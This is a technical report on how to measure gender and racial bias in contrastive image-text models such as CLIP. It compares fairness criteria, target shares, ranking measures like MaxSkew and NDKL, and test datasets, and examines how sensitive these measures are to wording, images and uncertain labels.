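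| Rule | Flagged (A, B) | Parity gap | Error rate (A, B) | True-positive rate (A, B) | False-positive rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 40, 20 | 20 points | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Miss 10 in A, wrongly flag 10 in B | 30, 30 | 0 | 10%, 10% | 75%, 100% | 0%, 12.5% |
| Miss 20 in A | 20, 20 | 0 | 20%, 0% | 50%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Flag nobody | 0, 0 | 0 | 40%, 20% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

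Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under any rule satisfying statistical parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of each group that has the condition). Here the difference is 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

A group's error rate is at least the difference between the share the rule flags and the share who have the condition, because every surplus or missing flag is an error. If the rule flags a share $q$ of both groups, the two error rates add up to at least $|0.4-q|+|q-0.2|$, which is at least 0.2. By the same reasoning, allowing the flagged shares to differ by 5 points lowers this minimum to 0.15.

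The rule that flags 30 people in each group shows why equal accuracy is a weak criterion. It is 90% accurate in both groups and satisfies parity exactly, yet it misses a quarter of the people in A who have the condition and none of those in B. If the flag leads to treatment, the rule harms group A, and neither criterion detects the harm.

Flagging nobody satisfies both parity and equalized odds, just as a model that gives every pair the same score satisfies score parity. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, a 2024 paper, states that a constant prediction trivially satisfies statistical parity and accuracy parity. The accuracy parity claim holds only when the groups have equal base rates. In the example, they don't, and flagging nobody misclassifies 40% of A and 20% of B.

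Hardt and colleagues conclude that statistical parity is seriously flawed, partly because it rules out a perfect predictor. Berk and colleagues describe how statistical parity could lead a court to jail women who pose no danger so that it releases men and women at equal rates.

These objections assume that the classifier can determine whether someone has the condition. Suppose instead, as in the nurse example, that a portrait reveals only the person's group. Then a perfect classifier is impossible, and ranking people by how likely they are to have the condition puts everyone in A above everyone in B.

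Equalized odds also forbids that ranking. When the image contains no evidence of the condition, people with and without it have the same distribution of scores within each group. Equalized odds requires people with the condition to have the same distribution of scores in both groups, so the two groups' overall distributions must also match, which is score parity. The two criteria are therefore equivalent in this case, and they can conflict only when the image contains evidence of the condition.

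### Which criterion suits which query

Parity is therefore a sound demand where nothing in the image settles the query and a doubtful one where something does.

| Kind of query | Example | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|---|
| No visible truth | "a trustworthy person" | Score parity |
| Visible truth unrelated to the attribute | "a person cooking" | Equalized odds |
| Legitimate historical or contextual link | "19th century dockworker" | Conditional statistical parity |
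| Names the attribute | "a mother" | Equal accuracy by group |

For the query "a trustworthy person", the ideal response to a portrait would be to decline to answer, and some chatbot tests reward this. *FairLens* (2026) tests eight models that answer questions about images in hiring, legal and healthcare settings. It checks whether a model answers "Cannot tell" or attaches an unsupported label, such as a profession, to people from particular groups, and it also reports a demographic parity gap. A contrastive model cannot decline, because it scores every image against every text. Giving all groups the same distribution of scores is the closest it can come to withholding judgment about a group.

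For "a person cooking", the tester can label each picture by whether it shows cooking and compare men and women within each label. If the collection has 60 pictures of men cooking and 20 of women cooking, three-quarters of the results can be men without indicating bias. Lower scores for the pictures of women would be a sign of bias if they showed cooking as clearly as the pictures of men.

For the dockworker, the legitimate factors might be the period, the harbour and the work clothes. More of the pictures with those features show men, so conditional parity allows mostly male results, but a woman in the same clothes on the same quay should score as high as a man. Berg and colleagues link conditional statistical parity to their aim of reducing bias while keeping the model's image representations accurate.

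However, the choice of legitimate factors can decide the outcome. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that seemingly legitimate factors usually correlate with race to some extent. If a collection shows fewer women than men in suits, a tester who holds suits constant for the query "a boss" will excuse part of the gender gap in the results. No one can determine from the data alone whether a suit is evidence of being a boss or part of the stereotype.

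Equalized odds cannot be used to compare men and women on the query "a mother", because no picture of a man is a true match, so men have no true-positive rate. A better test is whether the model recognises mothers as accurately as it recognises fathers. Since "a mother" does not specify race, the tester can also apply equalized odds across racial groups of women.

### The target shares

Tests that count the people in search results, including the ranking measures MaxSkew and NDKL, need a target share for each group. Three common choices are equal shares, the groups' shares in the image collection, and their shares in some outside population.

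Different fairness criteria can lead to opposite conclusions about the same search results. Suppose women appear in 60% of a collection of nurse photographs and make up 85% of the country's nurses, and a search for "a nurse" returns 70 pictures of women in its top 100. Women are then overrepresented relative to the collection but underrepresented relative to the workforce.

| Target | Women's target share | Verdict on 70 women in the top 100 |
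|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | Women over-represented by 20 points |
| Shares in the collection | 60% | Women over-represented by 10 points |
| Shares among the country's nurses | 85% | Women under-represented by 15 points |

Score parity corresponds to the collection's shares, so using any other target can make a model with perfect score parity look biased.

The tests of racial bias by Ali and colleagues show how this can happen. Their ranking measure uses a target of equal shares, which is 14.3% for each of the seven racial groups in FairFace. They report that 19% of the pictures in FairFace show people labelled White and 11% show people labelled Middle Eastern. A model with perfect score parity would return roughly those proportions, so measured against the equal target, it would over-represent White people by a third and under-represent Middle Eastern people by nearly a quarter.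 The discrepancy is smaller for gender, since 53% of the pictures show men.

Berg and colleagues suggest a 50% target for "this person has a degree in mathematics", to ensure statistical parity. That works if half the pictures show men. In a collection that was 70% men, the target would violate parity, because men would have to be selected at less than half the rate of women to reach it.

Population shares are appealing when users want search results to reflect the world, but someone has to choose the population. The share of nurses who are women differs between countries and decades, and a model used worldwide has no single reference population. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues define representation bias in a dataset as the largest difference between a group's actual share and a target share $\pi$, and they leave $\pi$ open because the desired mix depends on the context.

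The purpose of the search may be the best guide to choosing a fairness criterion. Ali and colleagues consider someone who wants pictures of scientists for recruiting materials. Readers who never see a scientist like themselves may conclude that the job is not for them, so showing equal shares of men and women can make sense even if the collection is mostly men. If a system instead uses the scores to select individuals, such as job applicants, taking equal shares from an unequal pool would lower the chances of each person in the larger group.

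### A taxonomy, and the problem of unlimited labels

Ali and colleagues turned considerations like these into a taxonomy. It classifies tasks by whether they concern people, whether they are objective or subjective, and whether their purpose calls for independence or diversity. A task is objective if people from different backgrounds are likely to agree on the labels. Independence means making decisions without regard to group, and diversity means representing the groups equally in the results.

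For objective tasks about people, such as finding pictures of someone wearing glasses, independence means equal true-positive rates, and diversity means equal numbers of correct results from each group. For subjective tasks, such as separating "criminal" from "innocent person", independence means statistical parity. Diversity then requires

$$P(\hat Y=1,\;Z=z_1)=P(\hat Y=1,\;Z=z_2)$$

where $Z$ is the group. The comma means "and", so this equation compares numbers of selected people rather than rates of selection. If 70% of a collection shows men, the model must select women at 7/3 times the rate of men to satisfy it. Parity demands equal rates, so a model that selects anyone at all can satisfy both only if the groups are equally large.

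Under the taxonomy, tasks that don't concern people require only good performance if they are objective, while subjective ones, such as "a beautiful building", are out of scope. The taxonomy is useful mainly because testers have to state a purpose. Ali and colleagues argue that many papers on repairing models enforce "unexamined value judgments" through their choice of metrics.

They acknowledge that the line between objective and subjective is hard to draw, and cite Microsoft's decision to withdraw a service that inferred emotions from faces after experts pointed to the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are. Agreement among labellers is a useful sign that a truth is visible, but labellers could also agree on a wrong label because they share a stereotype.

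Contrastive models have an open vocabulary, meaning that users can supply any text as a label. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that statistical parity and equalized odds "do not extend easily" to such systems and may give contradictory results in different set-ups.

Suppose every portrait, of a man or a woman, scores 0.25 for "doctor" and 0.26 for "teacher", while "nurse" scores 0.22 for men and 0.27 for women. If the candidate labels are "doctor" and "nurse", the classifier labels all the men "doctor" and all the women "nurse", a parity gap of 100 percentage points. If they are "doctor" and "teacher", it labels everyone "teacher" and the gap is zero. Men and women have the same "doctor" score in both cases, so whether the classifier assigns that label fairly depends on the other candidate label.

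Testing is still useful within this limit. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues themselves measure association bias with an extension of statistical parity. They fix a list of occupations, compare each occupation's name with an empty text, and average the differences between men and women. The result holds for those occupations, that comparison and those images. To learn how a deployed system behaves, a tester should use the labels and the kind of pictures its users will supply.

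### Whether a tester may call a query neutral

The strongest criticism of neutral queries comes from work on language models. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness research often treats any difference between groups as prejudice. One of their examples is Google's Gemini, which generated images of racially diverse Nazis. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rest on the assumption that a model should treat groups alike. A model that ignored all group differences could get a perfect score on these benchmarks.

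They also distinguish descriptive tests, which compare a model's answers with the world as it is, from normative tests, which compare them with the world as it should be. Many benchmarks are neither. For example, some measure which jobs a model names after "The woman worked as" without specifying whether the answers should match employment figures or an ideal. An image search for "a CEO" has the same ambiguity, and applying a parity test resolves it in favour of an ideal without telling the user.

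Existing query lists partly support this criticism. Ali and colleagues tested for racial parity on pairs of labels for which they "believe" there should be no disparity, including "muslim" and "atheist". A face doesn't show what someone believes, but religion varies with ancestry across the world, and a headscarf in the picture is evidence of religion, so another tester could reasonably leave the pair out.

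A tester who declares nothing neutral, however, has no baseline and can't call any skew a fault. The tester can't leave the decision to statistics either. Hardt and colleagues show that situations people would judge differently can produce exactly the same joint distribution of scores, groups and true answers. No test that uses only those quantities can tell the situations apart, so someone has to bring in a judgment from outside. For words like "trustworthy", that judgment is easy to defend because it requires only that a face is no evidence of character, not that all groups are alike in every respect.

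The work on language models also suggests how to avoid rewarding a model for ignoring differences between groups. In each of the eight benchmarks that Wang, Phan and colleagues built, half of the 2,000 questions should be answered by treating groups differently and half by treating them alike. A tester of a contrastive model can likewise add queries on which the groups' scores should differ, such as "a mother" and "19th century dockworker".

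A model may fail such a control through ignorance rather than an unwillingness to distinguish groups. For example, a model that ranks women as high as men for the dockworker query may not recognise a 19th-century dock. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), a follow-up covering ten language models, uses only the normative questions because a wrong answer to a factual one may also come from ignorance.

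Dwork and colleagues faced a similar problem with their approach to fairness, which needs a measure of how similar two people are for a given task. They wanted that measure to be public and open to continual revision, and thought a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose it. A list of neutral queries can also be public, with a result for each query as well as the average. Readers who don't accept "attractive" or "rich" as neutral can then see how much of a model's measured bias remains without them.

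## Measuring alignment and score parity on the same model

With the queries and criteria settled, most of what remains is arithmetic on one table of scores. A tester can proceed in this order:

1. Choose images with group labels, and record each group's share of the collection.
2. Write every query in several wordings, such as "a photo of a smart person" and "this person is smart".
3. Encode each image and each text once, and compute the score of every image with every text.
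4. Report alignment, using Recall@k on captioned images and zero-shot accuracy on categorised ones, for the whole collection and for each group.
5. Report score parity on each neutral query, along with results for the control queries on which the groups should differ.

The alignment and score parity results have to come from the same version of the model, because a change that improves one can damage the other. Berg and colleagues measured both on CLIP but used different pictures for each, so their recall figures don't measure how well the model represents a cropped face.

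They put 33 adjectives into eight templates and averaged the results, so the outcome depends less on any one phrase. The spread between wordings is also worth reporting, since a gap that appears in only one may reflect the phrase more than the concept.

### The test images

Two of the usual collections contain only faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) gathered 108,501 photographs for *FairFace*, mostly from Flickr, with some from Twitter and newspapers. They labelled a random sample, used it to estimate each country's racial mix, and adjusted how many pictures they took from each country so that White faces would not dominate. Three crowd workers judged each face, and a label was kept if at least two agreed.

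Kärkkäinen and Joo detected these faces in real photographs, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a catalogue of datasets, also traces them to a public set of Flickr images. Berg and colleagues mistakenly describe the faces as the output of a GAN, a type of image generator, and say the collection's "synthetic nature" protects privacy. The error doesn't affect the bias measurements, but the privacy argument fails because the faces belong to real people.

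UTKFace has about 20,000 faces from two older collections and the web, and it groups Latino and Middle Eastern people under "Others". Kärkkäinen and Joo warn that collecting faces with search terms such as "Asian boy" may return stereotypical faces or celebrities.

The other collections show people in full scenes. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) describes PHASE, for which crowd workers labeled 35,347 people in 18,889 captioned web images. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) describes MIAP, for which annotators marked everyone in 100,000 photographs from Google's Open Images. The original labels had missed people in about 30% of these photographs. The omissions were more strongly associated with feminine-looking people than with masculine-looking ones, so a tester using the old labels could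 have mistaken a mixed group for a group of men.

In *FACET* (2023), Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues at Meta hired trained annotators to label 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs. Each person has at least one of 52 class labels, such as "nurse" or "guitarist".

| Collection | Images | Group labels | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,501 faces | Gender, age, seven racial groups | Parity on queries about character |
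| UTKFace | About 20,000 faces | Gender, age, five racial groups | Checking results from FairFace |
| PHASE | 18,889 captioned scenes | Gender, age, skin tone, ethnicity | Recall@k by group, parity |
| MIAP | 100,000 scenes | Gender presentation, age | Parity in everyday photographs |
| FACET | 32,000 scenes | Gender presentation, age, skin tone | Zero-shot accuracy by group |

The labels in all five record how people look to others. Schumann and colleagues and Gustafson and colleagues use the term "gender presentation" because a photograph can't establish someone's gender identity.

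### Is alignment equally good for every group?

The images in PHASE have captions, so the dataset can be used to test image-text alignment directly. Garcia and colleagues used each of the 4,614 images in its validation set as a query, ranked all the captions by CLIP score, and recorded how often the image's own caption came near the top.

| Group | Images | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
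| Men | 1,950 | 32.0% | 63.1% |
| Women | 1,617 | 30.6% | 59.1% |
| Lighter skin | 3,166 | 30.2% | 59.9% |
| Darker skin | 318 | 31.1% | 62.3% |
| Babies and children | 350 | 44.0% | 74.0% |
| Young adults | 1,349 | 30.4% | 60.9% |
| Adults | 1,509 | 27.3% | 55.9% |
| Seniors | 128 | 44.5% | 71.1% |

Alignment was somewhat worse for women, with Recall@10 4 points lower than for men. That gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.4-point gap in favour of darker skin is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. For ethnicity, the samples are often too small to use. Recall@10 was 75% for people perceived as Middle Eastern and 56% for those perceived as Southeast Asian, but each group had only 16 images, with 12 and 9 successes respectively.

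Recall differs most between age groups, and the two groups with the most data have the lowest recall. The captions may be part of the reason. A caption is more likely to mention age when it describes a baby or an old person, and mentioning age leaves fewer similar captions to compete with it. Garcia and colleagues suggest something similar for skin tone, which people tend to mention only when it is dark. Recall by group therefore depends on how people wrote the captions as well as on the model.

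*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) condenses such results into one number. It rescales the groups' recalls to add up to 1 and computes their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from equal shares. KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero when they match. For men and women in PHASE, whose Recall@5 was 53.2% and 49.8%, it is about 0.0005. The value depends only on the ratio between the recalls, so a poor model with recalls of 10% and 9% gets the same value as a good one with 80% and 72%. This makes the number hard to interpret without the recalls.

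FACET allows a similar comparison for zero-shot classification. Gustafson and colleagues had CLIP's ViT-B/32 model label pictures that each showed one person, then compared its recall (the share of a class's pictures it labeled correctly) for men and women within each class. Recall was higher for women among dancers (by 21.7 points) and nurses (12.9), and higher for men among gardeners (16.4) and craftspeople (13.6). Many of the gaps match stereotypes, but recall for "horseman" was 4.5 points higher for women.

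Equalized odds is a suitable criterion here because these classes are visible in the picture. It compares both true-positive and false-positive rates across groups, while the recall gap covers only true positives. If CLIP simply assigned "nurse" to more women, its recall for female nurses would rise, but it would also mislabel more female doctors. A tester has to report false-positive rates by group to detect this.

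### Comparing the scores

For score parity, the simplest measure is the difference between two groups' mean scores on a query $T$:

$$\text{gap}(T)=\operatorname{mean}_{I\in a}s(I,T)-\operatorname{mean}_{I\in b}s(I,T)$$

The sign of the score gap shows which group scores higher on the query. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the query's scores makes it easier to interpret. A gap of 0.014 is large if the standard deviation is 0.02 and unimportant if it is 0.1.

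However, the mean gap does not reflect differences in spread. In the earlier case where both groups average 0.24, suppose the scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for men and 0.01 for women. Then 15.9% of the men and only 2.3% of the women score above 0.26, so in a balanced collection men make up about 87% of the pictures above 0.26.

A distance between the distributions detects this. One common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest difference at any cut-off $x$ between the shares of the two groups that score $x$ or less:

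$$D(T)=\max_x\big|P(s\le x\mid a)-P(s\le x\mid b)\big|$$

This measure follows the definition of score parity closely, since it is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical. In the example it is about 0.16, so no cut-off can produce selection rates that differ by more than about 16 percentage points. It does not show which group has the advantage, so testers should report it with the mean gap.

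A third approach is to train a classifier to predict the group from the scores. Berg and colleagues' repair method includes one, a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units that takes an image's scores on all the training queries as input. If the classifier predicts gender on new images more accurately than always guessing the larger group would, the scores carry information about gender. In the example with unequal spread, a classifier with one cut-off can be right 58% of the time, while one that guesses "woman" for middling scores and "man" for extreme ones can reach 66%.

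Such a classifier is a stricter test than score parity when it uses several queries together. Suppose half the men score high on both "smart" and "kind" and the other half score low on both, while half the women score high only on "smart" and the other half only on "kind". Men and women have the same score distribution on each query, so parity holds, yet the two scores together identify everyone's gender. However, chance-level accuracy is weak evidence of parity, because the classifier may be too simple or have too few training images to find a pattern.

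### Comparing the rankings

Users of a search engine see an order and not the scores, and several measures use only the order. MaxSkew@k compares the top $k$ results with a target. If $p_A$ is group $A$'s share of those results and $q_A$ is its desired share, then

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_A\,\ln\frac{p_A}{q_A}$$

If the top 1,000 results from a balanced pool include 631 men and 369 women, the logarithm is $\ln(0.631/0.5)=0.233$ for men and $\ln(0.369/0.5)=-0.304$ for women. The larger value, 0.233, is also the average Berg and colleagues report for CLIP's ViT-B/16 model on gender.

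That figure is an average over queries, so individual queries may be much more or less skewed. It also doesn't show which gender the model favours, since 631 women would give 0.233 too. A model that favours men on half the queries and women on the other half can get the same average as one that always favours men.

MaxSkew values for different $k$ are not comparable, because the value expected by chance depends on $k$. In a random ordering of a large balanced collection, the top 1,000 will rarely split exactly 500 to 500, and the expected MaxSkew is about 0.025. For the top 10 it is about 0.21, nearly the value that CLIP gets at $k=1000$. When $k$ equals the size of a balanced collection, MaxSkew is zero for any ranking. Testers can estimate the MaxSkew expected by chance in their own set-up by shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating.

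MaxSkew values for different attributes are also hard to compare. Berg and colleagues found a MaxSkew of 0.549 for race on FairFace and describe racial bias as more than twice gender bias. With equal targets, the maximum is $\ln 2=0.69$ for two groups but $\ln 7=1.95$ for seven, so race can reach a higher value. FairFace's uneven racial mix also raises the value for race. Because 19% of its faces are labelled White, even perfect score parity gives $\ln(0.19\times 7)=0.29$ against equal targets.

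NDKL, short for normalised discounted cumulative KL divergence, avoids the choice of a single $k$. It computes the KL divergence between the actual and desired mix for the top result, the top two, the top three and so on, and takes a weighted average:

$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\,d_i,\qquad d_i=\sum_A p_{A,i}\ln\frac{p_{A,i}}{q_A},\qquad Z=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

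Here $p_{A,i}$ is group $A$'s share of the top $i$ results and $n$ is the length of the ranking. For the ranking man, man, man, woman with equal targets:

| Top results | Men, women | Divergence $d_i$ | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 0.693 | 0.631 | 0.437 |
| 3 | 3, 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.347 |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 0.131 | 0.431 | 0.056 |
| Total | | | 2.562 | 1.533 |

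The NDKL is $1.533/2.562$, or about 0.60. Putting the woman first lowers it to about 0.30, while MaxSkew@4 stays at 0.41 because the list contains the same four people. NDKL cannot reach zero in a list like this because the first result always belongs to one group, so even an alternating list (man, woman, man, woman) scores 0.28.

That floor nearly disappears in long lists, but so does the emphasis on the top positions. The weights fall so slowly that in a ranking of 10,000 images, the first ten positions together carry only about 0.5% of the total weight. NDKL over a whole collection can therefore be low even when the first page of results is badly skewed. Like MaxSkew, NDKL can't distinguish a ranking that favours men from one that favours women to the same degree.

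Bias@K does show direction. Wang and colleagues count the pictures among the top $K$ that show only men and those that show only women, and average this quantity over all queries:

$$\Delta_K=\frac{N_{\text{men}}-N_{\text{women}}}{N_{\text{men}}+N_{\text{women}}}$$

If no result shows a single gender, $\Delta_K$ counts as zero. A value of 1 means all men, and −1 means all women.

The ten portraits from the start of the report show how the measures relate to each other. All five men outrank all five women on "a smart person".

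| Measure | Ten portraits | Direction shown? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean score | 0.030 | Yes | Misses differences in spread |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 1 | No | Gives the top of the ranking no extra weight |
| Classifier accuracy | 100% | No | Depends on the classifier |
| Bias@5 | 1 | Yes | Ignores the make-up of the collection |
| MaxSkew@5 | 0.69 | No | Depends on $k$ and the target |
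| NDKL | 0.48 | No | Gives the top little weight in long lists |

A mean gap and a distance between distributions suit a general audit because neither needs a target share. Ranking measures better reflect what a search user sees, and are most informative when the cutoff $k$ is the number of results people look at.

### An early measurement on COCO

Wang and colleagues applied Bias@K to CLIP in 2021, when few people had tested such models on neutral queries. They used COCO, a photo collection with five human-written captions per image. An image counted as male if at least one caption had a masculine word and none had a feminine one, and as female in the reverse case. The queries were gender-neutral versions of the captions, as in their Flickr30K test.

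On sets of 1,000 test images, CLIP's Recall@10 was 88.0% and its Bias@10 was 0.2648. They describe this as about 6.4 of the top 10 images showing men. More exactly, men appear in $(1+0.2648)/2$, or 63%, of the results that show a single gender. SCAN, an older model that they trained on COCO itself, had a Bias@10 of 0.2506, so the skew isn't peculiar to models trained on the uncurated web. (They also tried to reduce it by removing some entries from CLIP's vectors.)

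Ali and colleagues' objection about the composition of the collection is strong here. A later count of COCO's validation set found 3,156 usable pictures of men and 1,568 of women, so 67% showed men. If Wang and colleagues' test images had a similar mix, a model with perfect parity would have returned at least as many pictures of men as CLIP did.

In their results, Bias@K rose from 0.09 for the top result to 0.26 for the top ten. The rule for empty cases lowers the first figure. A single result often shows no one, or a mixed group, and then counts as zero, which pulls the average down. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the top result is fairer. They recommend $K=10$ because the measure is more stable there.

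### Association tests and small changes in wording

Embedding association tests extend the Word Embedding Association Test, described earlier, to other models. They compare two sets of words, such as pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, in how strongly each leans towards one group. In the version for image-text models, $g(w)$ is the mean score of text $w$ with pictures of men minus its mean score with pictures of women. The effect size for word sets $C_1$ and $C_2$ is

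$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{w\in C_1}g(w)-\operatorname{mean}_{w\in C_2}g(w)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in C_1\cup C_2}\,g(w)}$$

Suppose $g$ is 0.004 for "smart", 0.002 for "honest", 0.001 for "stupid" and −0.001 for "dishonest". The mean is 0.003 for the two positive words and 0 for the two negative words. The standard deviation of all four gaps is 0.0018, so $d$ is about 1.7, close to the maximum of 2. Multiplying all four gaps by ten would leave $d$ unchanged, so a large effect size can come from trivially small gaps.

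Worse, adding 0.03 to every gap also leaves $d$ unchanged. All four words would then be strongly biased towards men, and the test cannot detect this gross failure of score parity. An effect size of zero means that the two sets of words have the same average gap, which could be far from zero.

The example also shows how sensitive the test is to wording. If a new wording shifts each gap by just 0.003, down for the favourable words and up for the unfavourable ones, $d$ becomes −1.7. Berg and colleagues found that small changes in the template produced both positive and negative effect sizes on FairFace, and again on UTKFace. They suggest that the test works poorly on long prompts because its designers intended it for single words, and they chose MaxSkew and NDKL instead because they are more consistent.

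That comparison makes the ranking measures look somewhat better than they should. Neither can be negative when the target shares add up to 1, so neither can change sign. If a new wording moved the advantage from men to women, MaxSkew could stay the same. To check whether a result is stable across wordings, a tester needs a measure that shows which group is favored, such as the mean gap or the share of men in the top results.

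### The same model on different photographs

Measured bias can depend as much on the test images as on the model. Berg and colleagues measured a gender MaxSkew@1000 of 0.233 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 on FairFace but only 0.034 on UTKFace. The lower score corresponds to about 517 images of one gender in the top 1,000, which is close to chance. Both collections consist of faces, but Berg and colleagues note that they differ in lighting, colour quality and camera angle. A reported gender bias of 0.233 is therefore incomplete without the name of the test set.

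Results can also vary within one collection. Ramos and colleagues grouped the PHASE images by their position in the vector spaces of 29 CLIP models, which produced five themes, including sports, music and guitars. They then ranked the models by how unequal their recall was for men and women. The ranking on the full collection correlated at 0.59 with the ranking on watermarked pictures, but at −0.01 with the ranking on sports and −0.12 with the ranking on guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest bias overall had the highest bias on guitars.

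This probably overstates how much the models' real behaviour varies. A themed group can have only about 100 images. If 50 show men and 50 show women, the difference in recall has a standard error of about 10 points, which is enough noise to reorder any ranking of similar models. Even so, a tester has no reason to assume that an overall result holds for the kind of images a particular application uses.

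### Objects and backgrounds

Photographs of men and women differ in objects and setting as well as in the people. If a collection shows more men with tools and more women in kitchens, even a model that is insensitive to gender could give the two groups different scores for "engineer". *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) tests how much such differences matter in FACET, MIAP, PHASE and COCO-gender, a version of COCO's validation set with gender labels.

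They first checked whether a person's gender can be predicted from the surroundings. From each picture they extracted one kind of information, such as a list of the detected objects or the scene with the person blacked out, and trained a classifier to predict gender from that alone. On balanced samples, where random guessing is right half the time, the object lists gave 71–81% accuracy and the scenes 58–66%. Colour, represented by the picture shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, gave 56–68%. Lighting was no better than chance except in PHASE, where it gave 60%.

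They then altered the pictures slightly and measured MaxSkew@1000 again. The alterations were to black out 10–30% of the objects, blur the background, shift the colours or change the brightness. In a check with human viewers, people still saw the same gender at least 99.5% of the time. The queries covered 85 adjectives and 97 occupations, and the samples had equal numbers of men and women. For CLIP's ViT-B/32 model, the mildest alterations had these effects:

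| Collection | Original | 10% of objects masked | Background lightly blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.142 |
| FACET | 0.160 | 0.127 | 0.172 |
| MIAP | 0.204 | 0.171 | 0.213 |
| PHASE | 0.180 | 0.158 | 0.250 |

By their calculation, masking a tenth of the objects changed the measured bias by 17% on average, and the light blur changed it by 43% on PHASE. Changing the brightness mostly had little effect. Across features and collections, the better a feature predicted gender, the more altering that feature changed the measured bias (a correlation of 0.54 for the CLIP-type models). They conclude that current benchmarks measure responses to incidental features "rather than actual gender bias".

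The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that the objects in the pictures seem to account for part of the measured bias while the background seems to reduce it. The paper reports only the size of each change in bias, but its figures also show a consistent direction. In all 20 combinations of five models and four collections, mild masking lowered the measured bias and mild blurring raised it. If the measurements were merely unreliable, each edit would have raised the bias in some combinations and lowered it in others.

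The effect of blurring fits the earlier account of contrastive training, in which a model's scores depend more on gender when the picture contains less other evidence. Masking objects also removes evidence, so this account can't be the whole explanation. But objects predict gender much better than backgrounds do, and hiding them may remove more of the difference between the groups than of the evidence about the query.

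Score parity concerns the scores that a collection's pictures actually receive, even when the surroundings affect those scores. If women's photographs get lower scores for "engineer" because more of them show kitchens, parity fails on that collection and a search will rank the women lower. A tester can't conclude, however, that the model responds to gender itself, or that the same gap will appear in other photographs. Pictures that differ only in the person's gender would separate the effect of gender from that of the surroundings, but making them usually takes an image generator, and Hirota and colleagues avoided generators because they bring biases of their own.

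They recommend that testers report each bias score together with its average change under such alterations, which is sensible and needs no new images. They also propose combining the two as $\text{bias}\times(1+\alpha\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change. Two separate numbers are clearer, because the combined score depends heavily on $\alpha$. One of their examples compares a model with a bias of 0.05 that changes by 10% with a model with a bias of 0.03 that changes by 50%. They consider the steadier model more reliably unbiased, but the formula gives it the lower score only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2.

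The alterations also changed the ranking of the models, though some of the models that switched places had nearly equal values to begin with. On COCO-gender, for example, a strong blur reversed the order of ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, whose original values differed by less than 0.002.

Cropping to the face removes most of the surroundings, although hair, make-up, expression and camera angle remain. Cropped faces suit a query such as "a trustworthy person", but a tester can't use them for "a person cooking", and people rarely search collections of them. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that faces capture only a narrow part of social bias, which extends to cultural objects, practices and places. Tests on faces and on full scenes measure different things, so a thorough evaluation includes both.

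### Uncertain labels and crossed groups

Every measure by group depends on the group labels, and some labels are much less reliable than others. In PHASE, three workers labelled each person. All three agreed on gender for 92.5% of people, on ethnicity for 50.9%, and on skin tone for only 27.1%. Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.89, 0.41 and 0.24 respectively. For skin tone, it rose to 0.59 when Garcia and colleagues merged the six levels into two, lighter and darker. Even the agreement on ethnicity may be partly due to the workers' similar backgrounds, since 74% were from the United States.

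Girrbach and colleagues checked labels for LAION-400M and found that annotators often disagreed over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. A measured gap between groups that annotators often confuse is less trustworthy than one between groups they rarely confuse.

Random errors in group labels make gaps look smaller. If two groups are equally large and 15% of the labels in each are wrong, the measured difference in mean scores is only 70% of the true one, so a gap of 0.020 appears as 0.014. Errors that aren't random can make gaps look larger. For example, if annotators rely on clothing to decide who looks Middle Eastern, and the model's scores also depend on that clothing, the measured gap will overstate how much the scores depend on ethnicity.

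The makers of the test sets disagree about whether to label race. Gustafson and colleagues left it out of FACET, arguing that race is not visually salient, that labelling it can worsen bias, and that misclassification causes distress. They recorded skin tone instead, but warn against using it as a proxy for race. Kärkkäinen and Joo labelled race because skin colour varies with the lighting and can't distinguish, for example, East Asian from White faces. Both objections seem right, so a test of racial bias has to use either uncertain labels or a different attribute.

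Testing each attribute separately can also hide a gap completely. Suppose four equally large groups have these mean scores on "a trustworthy person":

| | Men | Women | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Black | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.24 | |

The gender gap and the racial gap are both zero, even though white women and Black men score 0.04 lower than white men and Black women. If scores have the same spread within each of the four groups, even the full distributions match for men and women and for Black and white people. The problem shows up only when all four groups are compared.

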